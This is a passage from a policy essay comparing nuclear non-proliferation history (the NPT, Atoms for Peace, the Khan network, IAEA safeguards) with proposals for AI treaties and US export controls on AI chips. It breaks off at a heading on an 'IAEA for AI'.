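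In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans argues that the decision to build nuclear weapons is so uncertain and momentous that most leaders avoid it. Those who go ahead combine a deep fear of a foreign enemy with great pride in their nation. He measured both attitudes by coding the speeches of French, Australian, Argentine and Indian leaders. Such leaders are rare, so his argument directly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. It is less useful for prediction, because nobody knows who will lead a country in twenty years.

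### Five decisions

**South Africa** built six bombs while it was isolated over apartheid and fighting in Angola, where Cuba had sent troops to support the other side. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1989, after Cuba had agreed to leave and the Cold War had eased, and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. The security model fits this case well, and so does Solingen's argument, since de Klerk wanted to end the sanctions. He may also not have wanted a future black government to inherit the bombs.

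Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads on its territory when it became independent in 1991, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine gave up the warheads by 1996 in return for reactor fuel, American money and a written promise by Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. The security model would have predicted that Ukraine would try to take control of the weapons, but its leaders feared isolation and wanted Western governments to accept the new state. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, so any government considering a similar offer will want stronger guarantees than a written promise.

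**Libya** joined the NPT in 1975 and later bought centrifuge equipment and a bomb design on the black market. Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States. He wanted to escape sanctions, which fits Solingen's argument. Much of the equipment was still in crates, which fits Hymans's. In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with help from NATO air power. North Korean officials often cite his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

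**Sweden** was neutral and had no formal security guarantee, so under the security model it was a likely nuclear state. CIA analysts noted in 1963 that its government had several times seemed close to a decision but had put it off. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the armed forces began to worry that a bomb program would take money from aircraft and tanks. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and had ended its weapons research by the early 1970s. Domestic politics mattered most, although Swedish planners also expected American help in a war.

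South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s because the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 of its soldiers. Washington threatened to withhold support for South Korea's nuclear power industry and to reconsider the alliance. Seoul cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976 and ended the programme for fear of losing its remaining American protection. Polls regularly find that about 70% of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, but their government has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

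No single theory explains all five cases. Outside pressure or reward mattered in Ukraine, Libya and South Korea, where each government wanted something that only other countries could provide.

### Did the treaty do the work?

Few states have built the bomb since 1970, but the NPT may not be the reason, because a state that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by joining. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in the bomb and all of them join. Of the 20 that are interested, ten join and ten stay out, and five in each group start a weapons programme. Then 5 of the 90 members start one, or about 6%, compared with 5 of the 10 outsiders, or 50%. Outsiders are nine times as likely as members to seek the bomb, even though the treaty has changed no state's behaviour.

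Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) estimates how likely each of 154 countries was, in any given year from 1945 to 2000, to start exploring the bomb, pursue it seriously or acquire it. Long-running rivalries and frequent military disputes raised the chances, and an alliance with a great power lowered them. Economic growth raised them in poor countries but lowered them in rich ones. Whether a country was a democracy made little difference. These results suggest that threats, alliances and economic conditions explain much of the pattern that people attribute to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

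Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) tested whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It analysed the decision to start a weapons programme separately from whether a country ended up with weapons. NPT members were less likely to start programmes, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had slowed the spread of weapons worldwide. One would expect this pattern if the treaty mostly attracted states that had already decided to abstain.

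In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the possibility that countries joined the NPT because they already had little interest in nuclear weapons. They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate its willingness to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with similarly willing non-members. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence for the treaty, but a country's general attitude to treaties is only a rough guide to whether it secretly wants the bomb, and by the 1990s very few non-members were left for comparison.

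All of these studies rest on about two dozen attempts to build a bomb, so reclassifying a few cases can change the results. Mark Bell found in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) that most of the factors in this literature do little to predict cases that were not used to fit the models.

The treaty probably helped most in countries that were undecided. The 1963 estimate had predicted that an agreement would inhibit even countries that didn't sign it and would strengthen existing opponents of the bomb. In Sweden, signing let a divided government settle the question. The treaty also gave Washington a rule to cite when it pressed South Korea, and it let neighbours such as Argentina and Brazil, which joined in the 1990s, reassure each other. It did much less to stop determined governments, such as those of Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

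### What an AI treaty could offer

A treaty asking most countries not to develop frontier AI would also have to offer them something in return. Several proposals address this problem. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggests an international body that would certify whether each country regulates AI properly. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to buy products made with those countries' AI. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would have the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits with countries that accept the same rules, and keep chips from countries that might undercut those rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, considers a partnership that would develop advanced systems and distribute access to them.

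Most countries lost very little by forgoing nuclear weapons. The weapons bring in no income, and Hymans calls them useless for almost all military purposes. A country could give them up and still build nuclear power stations. Frontier AI's peaceful and military uses can't be separated this way, because the same model can write software, help scientists and attack computer networks. A country that went without frontier AI would lose income as well as power, and the loss would grow each year as the models improved.

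Let V be what a country would gain from having its own frontier developers and C the cost of creating them. Let A be the value of the access that a treaty offers and S the safety it gains because others abstain too. The country has a reason to join if

A + S > V − C.

Most countries placed little value on having the bomb, so modest benefits were enough to persuade them not to build it. Frontier AI may be worth much more to them, but it is also very expensive to develop. Most countries could not afford to compete, so a treaty that gave them access to it would be pure gain. Negotiations would be harder with the few that could compete, such as France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the richer Gulf states. In 1963 the equivalent list had eight countries, and most of them turned out not to want the bomb. Far more governments want their own AI industry. The cost of competing will also fall as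 developers learn to train models with less computation, so the treaty would need to offer more over time or make it harder for countries outside it to buy chips.

If a country uses a model over the internet, the supplier can cut it off in a dispute, so the country has reason to want its own. If the supplier hands over the weights instead, the country can leave the treaty and keep them, as North Korea did with its plutonium. Having several competing suppliers would make a cut-off less likely, but they would all have to apply the same rules.

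Non-nuclear states have complained for half a century that the nuclear powers have not met their disarmament obligations under Article VI of the NPT, but they have stayed in the treaty, largely because they gave up little by not building nuclear weapons. Countries that gave up frontier AI while the United States and China kept advancing would have less reason to be patient. A treaty that stopped everyone from advancing, like the one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would not need to offer countries other than the two leaders as much, because nobody would be pulling further ahead. It would have to compensate the leaders, since they would be giving up the most.

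## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology spread the bomb, and did export controls stop it?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire the bomb, but the United States had already been sharing it since the 1950s. India used a reactor and heavy water supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Supplier countries responded with stricter export controls, which the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan evaded for the next quarter of a century. The American government has met many of the same problems since it began controlling AI chip exports in 2022.

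### Atoms for Peace

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency. The agency would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity.

Eisenhower wanted to offer the public something better than an endless arms race and to put the Soviet Union on the defensive. He also saw a military advantage, writing in his diary two days after the speech that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. American companies hoped to sell reactors before British and Soviet ones did. Kenneth Osgood argues in *Total Cold War* (2006) that officials also expected talk of the peaceful atom to make people less afraid of the nuclear weapons that American forces were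 stationing in Europe.

The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but it never held the large stock of material that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States signed agreements with several dozen countries. It helped them buy small research reactors, supplied enriched uranium to run them, and trained their scientists in American laboratories. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, governments released hundreds of previously secret papers, including some on how to extract plutonium from spent fuel. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, had already warned his American counterpart, Dulles, that power reactors would also produce material for bombs.

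India shows how the sharing could go wrong. Canada agreed in 1955 to provide a 40-megawatt research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water to slow its neutrons. The reactor, which started in 1960, ran on natural uranium and was good at making plutonium. India promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier asked for inspections. Indian engineers then built a reprocessing plant using a method the Americans had published, with design advice from an American company. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States.

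On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using about 6 kg of plutonium from CIRUS. It called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promises. The argument had some basis, because the United States had spent years studying whether nuclear explosives could dig canals and harbours. But Washington had told India in 1970 that it would regard such an explosion as a misuse of the heavy water. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Indian physicists could probably have built a reactor on their own, as they later did, so the foreign help saved India years of work but did not determine whether it could build a bomb.

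### Did the help spread the bomb?

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat, and more likely to finish one. Fuhrmann argues that reactors and trained staff make a bomb cheaper and leaders more confident of success. About 80% of the countries that started weapons programmes had received civilian help first. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before anyone was offering it.

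The 80% figure proves little by itself, since most countries with any interest in nuclear science signed an agreement after 1955. Other scholars raised stronger objections in a 2010 exchange in *International Security*. Christoph Bluth replied that countries seek the bomb for security reasons, which civilian help does not create. A government that already wants a bomb may also seek civilian help as a cover, which would produce Fuhrmann's pattern even if the help had no effect. Matthew Kroenig had found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that the dangerous help was of a narrower kind: bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment and reprocessing. China gave such help to Pakistan, and France gave it to Israel in the 1950s.

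Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with power reactors, either operating or under construction, were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. A nuclear power programme brings expertise, but it also attracts scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies, and a country caught seeking weapons could lose its fuel supply and foreign partners. South Korea faced the threat of such losses in the 1970s.

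Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because they measured different things. A power station needs fuel and spare parts, which the supplier can cut off. A country that has received a research reactor, published papers and a thousand trained engineers can continue its nuclear work alone. The case for blaming Atoms for Peace is therefore strongest for the small research reactors and the training, which looked harmless at the time.

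### The suppliers organise

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members from exporting fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, unless IAEA safeguards cover what the buyer produces, but it does not list the equipment. In 1971 a group of supplier governments began meeting under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, to write a list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published it in September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test. It became known as a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

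France had not joined the treaty, so it stayed outside the committee. In 1975 the United States brought France together with Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, Canada and Japan in London, and these countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, covered technology as well as equipment and asked suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The group then held no general meeting for thirteen years. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for a secret weapons programme from companies in member countries. In 1992 the group added a second list, of dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. It also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which meant buyers had to open all their nuclear activities to inspectors rather than only the imported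 items.

The group's 48 members decide by consensus, but their guidelines are not a treaty. Each government applies them through its own laws and decides for itself whether to license a sale.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. President George W. Bush wanted India as a partner against China, and American companies wanted to sell it reactors. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and repeated that it would not test. Several small countries, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, held out until the last night of the talks. Supporters pointed out that inspectors would see more Indian reactors than before. Critics replied that India could now import uranium for its power stations and save its own for bombs. The exemption also weakened the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because India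 received the trade that treaty members get without giving up its weapons. China went on selling reactors to Pakistan, saying it had promised them before it joined the group in 2004.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Urenco is a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 1974, after India's nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. Soon afterward, FDO sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for about two weeks to help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs and a list of the companies that made the parts.

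Khan then bought from those companies. A Dutch firm sold Pakistan more than 6,000 tubes of very strong steel for centrifuge rotors. Swiss firms sold valves and a plant for handling uranium gas. A British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric supplied electrical equipment to control the centrifuges' speed, which the buyers said was for a textile mill. The trigger list named centrifuges but left out most of their parts, so much of this was legal. Britain restricted the electrical equipment after a member of parliament asked about it in 1978, but Pakistan already had enough to copy. By the mid-1980s, Pakistan could enrich uranium for a bomb.

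Khan began to sell through the suppliers and middlemen he had gained from Pakistan's own purchases. In 1987 his associates met Iranian officials in Dubai and sold them centrifuge drawings and sample parts, and more components followed in the 1990s. He sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when the network was exposed. Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles in those years, so many analysts suspect a trade. Libya was the most ambitious customer. From 1997 it ordered a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges, and Khan's associates also gave it a Chinese bomb design. Most estimates put the deal at about $100 million.

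No single country could supply so much without attracting attention, so the network spread the work. A factory in Malaysia machined centrifuge parts from 2002, and its owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey made motors and electronics, and a South African company built the pipework. Khan's main partner, a Sri Lankan businessman named Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, ran the business from Dubai, where traders could relabel goods and ship them on with little scrutiny.

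The CIA had meanwhile recruited members of the Tinner family, Swiss engineers who worked for Khan. In October 2003 British and American agents followed a consignment from Malaysia to Dubai, where it went aboard the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. At the German government's request the owners diverted the ship to Taranto, in Italy, and officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. The seizure made it much harder for Libya to deny its programme, but it did not start Libya's disarmament, because the country had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March. Gaddafi gave up the programme in December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Few outside experts believed the Pakistani government's claim that he had acted alone, because military aircraft had carried some of the goods.

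### What the nuclear controls missed, and what they achieved

The network bought parts and materials just below the thresholds on export control lists, moved goods through countries with loose rules, and relied on governments that preferred not to investigate. Pakistan's government was the obvious example, but the United States did the same. Washington needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army, and it did not cut off aid to Pakistan over the bomb until 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

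The controls still caused delay and expense. Libya spent years and a great deal of money and never had a working plant. Iran bought its first drawings in 1987 and did not run a full chain of centrifuges until 2006. Buying abroad also made programs easier to track. Foreign intelligence agencies have little to watch when a country can make everything at home, but Khan's customers depended on shipments that the CIA could follow and, according to press reports, sabotage.

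It is uncertain how much of the delay came from the controls. Hymans would blame Libya's delay on bad management, and Iran's leaders changed course more than once. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines centrifuge development in twenty countries and finds that small teams often built basic machines without much foreign help. If he is right, export controls work best against countries with weak engineering, and determined countries with good engineers can design around them. In April 2004 the UN Security Council tightened the rules by requiring every country to control its nuclear exports and make trafficking by private groups a crime.

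### American controls on AI chips

The United States can control exports of AI chips because Nvidia and a few other American companies design nearly all the best ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules, which Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls a quagmire. The table gives only the main steps.

| Date | Change | What happened next |
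|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips going to China | Nvidia designed slightly slower chips for Chinese buyers |
| October 2023 | Rules cover those chips, more countries, and firms abroad with Chinese parents | Chinese firms rented chips in other countries' data centres |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licences, and a control on the weights of some closed models | The Trump administration did not enforce it |
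| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 | BIS licensed hundreds of thousands of chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and for data centres that serve Chinese firms | Nvidia put some Southeast Asian orders on hold |

The slower chips of 2022 repeated Khan's trick of staying just below the limit, except that here the seller did it, openly and legally. Rented computing has no nuclear equivalent, because nobody can enrich uranium by logging in to a plant in another country. As demand for chips fell in China, it rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became top importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already barred this kind of rental. This seems inconsistent with its earlier advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access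 To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing power as a service fell outside the regulations.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries or Brazil. It also requires one to supply any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (Investing News Network, *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia*, 2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

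A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take ten years on 750 chips, but a Chinese company could stay just under the 750-chip limit at each of forty sites and finish in about three months. BIS anticipated this and adds together the chips in "linked data centers" that work as a unit. It is less clear how an operator would know that a customer was combining its chips with those of 39 competitors. Splitting a training run between distant sites is also slow and difficult, which may do more to prevent evasion than the wording of the rule.

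The exemptions are wide. American-owned operators in the five countries do not need the new licences, and the data-centre rule does not cover the systems that online shops and social media companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The same rule repealed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A company that may not send chips to China can therefore still send model weights trained on those chips.

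The largest exemption is for licensed sales. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is at least one generation behind its best chip. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold in the United States, and checks on who uses the chips. Congress later revealed that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in six months. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports, from a congressional summary, that Alibaba and ByteDance commented on the proposed conditions before BIS issued them. It is not clear whether their edits were accepted.

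Smuggling is smaller but persistent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. According to Reuters, smugglers send whole servers through third countries and intermediary companies, much as Khan's associates used Dubai. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, has been under investigation since 2024, and the United States added it to its trade blacklist in November. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

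BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or the loss of their favourable export status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Nuclear suppliers could seldom make such a strong threat, because few countries depended on them as much as Malaysia's data centres depend on Nvidia.

### Have the chip controls slowed China?

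Export controls on advanced chips have made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year.

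The effect on the models is harder to see. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have stayed within months of the leading closed ones while the controls were in force. But Chinese developers spent that period renting foreign chips, buying licensed ones and distilling American models, so the small gap does not show how they would do under controls that worked. It also does not show how far ahead they might be without controls. Having fewer chips probably hurts developers more by limiting how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

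Supporters of the H200 sales argue that a China that relies on American chips has something to lose, which resembles Miller's finding about power stations. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," Trump said in November, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Beijing seems to have understood this, and it limits H200 imports itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to get Chinese import licences case by case, and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, Chinese chips were taking over the home market. India reacted similarly to its isolation after 1974 by learning to make its own heavy water and reactors, although its nuclear power programme fell far behind its targets.

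The sales have stopped for now. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips in the three months to October, then told investors that it had ended the licensed shipments, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act. The bills would give Congress a say over chip exports, require chipmakers to track where their chips are, and press allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines. None is law yet.

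### Access in return for restraint

Atoms for Peace was meant to encourage other countries to cooperate, whereas export controls give them a reason to resent the supplier. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS proposed something similar to Atoms for Peace for AI. His proposed international system would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train the strongest models and monitor who is training them. Countries that joined would get easier access to powerful models for peaceful work. They could use a model for scientific discovery, Scharre said, "just not to make biological weapons".

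O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name and its opening from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that because AI is useful for almost everything, a policy borrowed from nuclear nonproliferation focuses too much on arms and raises false hopes of controlling who has the models.

Providing access to a model over the internet avoids the worst mistake of the 1950s, which was exporting technology that could not be recalled. Canada could not take back the CIRUS research reactor after India's test, but a company can cut off an online customer, much as a supplier can stop sending fuel to a power station. The protection is incomplete because customers can still distil the model, and Scharre himself worried that one leak of the weights would end the arrangement.

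It is less certain that the offer would attract anyone. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that most countries value the IAEA for "the carrots", such as help with radiotherapy and power stations. Companies already sell AI to nearly everyone, and he doubted that the market was leaving out customers who would need an agency's help. His objection was fair in 2023, but it has weakened since Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release. If the strongest models stay restricted, a government could offer access to them, for instance to help a country defend its banks and power grid.

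The American government already attaches conditions to access to its AI technology, but they concern loyalty to the United States. CNAS (2026) recommends making access depend on alignment with American security interests. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to a large purchase of Nvidia chips, but it can receive them without a licence only through approved companies, a measure meant to keep the chips from China. The arrangement does not stop the Emirates from training its own advanced models, which it already does.

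## Can inspectors detect a secret weapons programme?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors check civilian nuclear material in about 190 countries to find out whether any of them is secretly building a bomb. They are good at checking the plants they know about, but for most of the agency's history they had little power to look for others. They uncovered only one of the six best-known secret programmes through their normal work.

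### How safeguards work

A country that joins the treaty without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that hold it. Plant operators keep accounts, and about once a year they measure everything on site and compare the result with their books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

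Inspectors check these figures by counting fuel rods, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They aim to notice the loss of one significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, before anyone could turn it into a bomb. That gives them about a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for natural uranium.

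Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a container or door shows whether anyone has opened it, and inspectors check the camera records for unexplained movements or gaps.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect particles too small to see. The mix of isotopes in one uranium particle shows how enriched it is, and cleaning seldom removes every trace. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched uranium in a Tehran workshop that Iran had just renovated. Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts, and the agency later traced most of the particles to Pakistan. Analysts in Vienna also compare satellite images with the site plans that governments submit.

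If a government cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's head reports to its board of 35 countries, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force.

The agency does this with modest means. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which a little over a third goes to verification. Total resources come to €759 million. The agency employs about 2,500 people, roughly 300 of them inspectors, who carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). Some members pay late, and the European Union's diplomatic service warned in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (EEAS) that €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of what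 members owed for 2025.

### Why accounting is not enough

Accounting works well where inspectors can count the material in pieces, such as the fuel in a power reactor. It is much weaker in a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is dissolved in tanks and pipes. The plant Japan has been building at Rokkasho since 1993 would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. At that scale, a 1% measurement error would give the yearly balance an uncertainty (σ, one standard deviation) of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

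The inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. To keep false alarms to 5%, they must set the threshold at 1.65σ, or 132 kg. A real loss has to be larger still, because measurement errors will sometimes hide part of it. For a 95% chance of raising the alarm, the loss must be

1.65σ + 1.65σ = 3.3σ = 264 kg,

which is enough for 33 bombs. If someone took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, hardly more than if nobody had taken anything.

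More frequent measurements help. With a monthly balance, the uncertainty falls to about 7 kg and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect falls to 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. But a thief could take a little each month, and it is hard to measure the material inside a running plant.

These discrepancies occur in practice. In 2003 Japan disclosed that the plutonium measured at its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, was a total of 206 kg less than expected since 1977. Recalculation reduced the gap to 59 kg, which the operators attributed mostly to waste and measurement problems. The agency did not accuse Japan of diverting any of it, but could not have ruled that out from the accounts alone.

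Containment and surveillance compensate for this limitation because they do not depend on measuring the amount of plutonium. The plutonium in such a plant sits behind thick concrete, so there are few ways to take it out. Inspectors can put radiation detectors at each exit, cameras above the doors and seals on the tanks. A thief would then have to defeat these devices as well as keep the loss below the alarm threshold.

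### The Additional Protocol

None of this helps if a country has not declared the plant. When governments negotiated the comprehensive agreement in 1970 and 1971, countries with large nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, worried about cost and commercial secrets, so routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared plants. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere but hardly ever did.

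After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the agency's board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries that accept it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take samples. They still cannot search wherever they like, and the host may keep commercial secrets hidden from them.

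Under a comprehensive agreement alone, the agency concludes only that a country's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the country also has the protocol, the agency can conclude, usually after several years of study, that all of the country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 countries had comprehensive agreements, 137 of them also had the protocol, and 75 received the broader conclusion.

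The protocol is voluntary, and the countries without it include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Another four countries (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan) had no comprehensive safeguards agreement at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

The protocol can expose undeclared work, as it did in South Korea. It took effect there in 2004, and that summer the government admitted that its scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium, to as much as 77%. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but inspectors had not known about the experiment.

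### Six secret programmes

In the table, the delay runs from the start of the hidden work to its discovery, and the dates are approximate.

| Country | What it hid | Who found it | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Enrichment by several methods, and work on a bomb | Inspectors with special UN powers after the Gulf War, with help from a defector and American intelligence | 10 years | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
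| North Korea, 1992 | Plutonium that it had extracted and not declared | The IAEA, from samples, then American satellites | 3 years | It refused a special inspection, froze its reactor in 1994 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| South Africa, 1993 | Six bombs, built outside the treaty | Its own government, after dismantling them | Nearly 20 years | The IAEA checked the plant records and found no sign of missing material |
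| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges and a bomb design from the Khan network | British and American intelligence | 6 years, or over 20 for early experiments | Libya gave up its equipment |
| Iran, 2002 | An enrichment plant at Natanz, and tests with undeclared uranium | An exiled opposition group | 17 years | Referral in 2006, sanctions, and the 2015 deal |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor suited to making plutonium | Israeli intelligence | 6 years | Israel bombed it, and the Security Council took no action |

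The agency's worst failure was in Iraq. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check its reactor fuel, while scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the same site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to extract the uranium from that fuel between inspections and make one bomb, but the war began before the work was finished. Afterwards Iraq tried to hide the enrichment equipment, and in June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors photographing it on trucks.

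In North Korea the agency did much better. The government said it had extracted plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. Plutonium slowly produces another element, americium, so chemists can estimate when someone separated it. The samples pointed to several extractions over about three years. The United States then supplied satellite images of two apparent waste stores, and the agency demanded to inspect the sites.

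The agency caught North Korea fourteen years before its first nuclear test, but the Security Council could not agree on a response strong enough to stop it. In Syria, detection and enforcement both failed. The United States told the agency about the reactor in April 2008, seven months after Israel had destroyed it. In 2011 the board referred the case to the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed any action. Detection also failed at first in Iran, but since 2003 governments have mostly disagreed about what to do with what inspectors reported. The agency stopped all inspections on the ground in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA 2026).

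The Syrian case also shows how much the agency depends on tips, which governments can withhold and which can be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American government claimed that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme. The IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of this, and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. Both findings were correct, but they did not prevent the invasion.

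*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews this record and finds that inspections under the older comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although the countries concerned either gave up or were caught before they had a bomb. It finds no known major failure under the newer Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the protocol works, because none of the six countries had it in force while hiding its work. Governments with something to hide are the least likely to accept the protocol, and an undetected programme would not appear in the record.

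### An "IAEA for AI"

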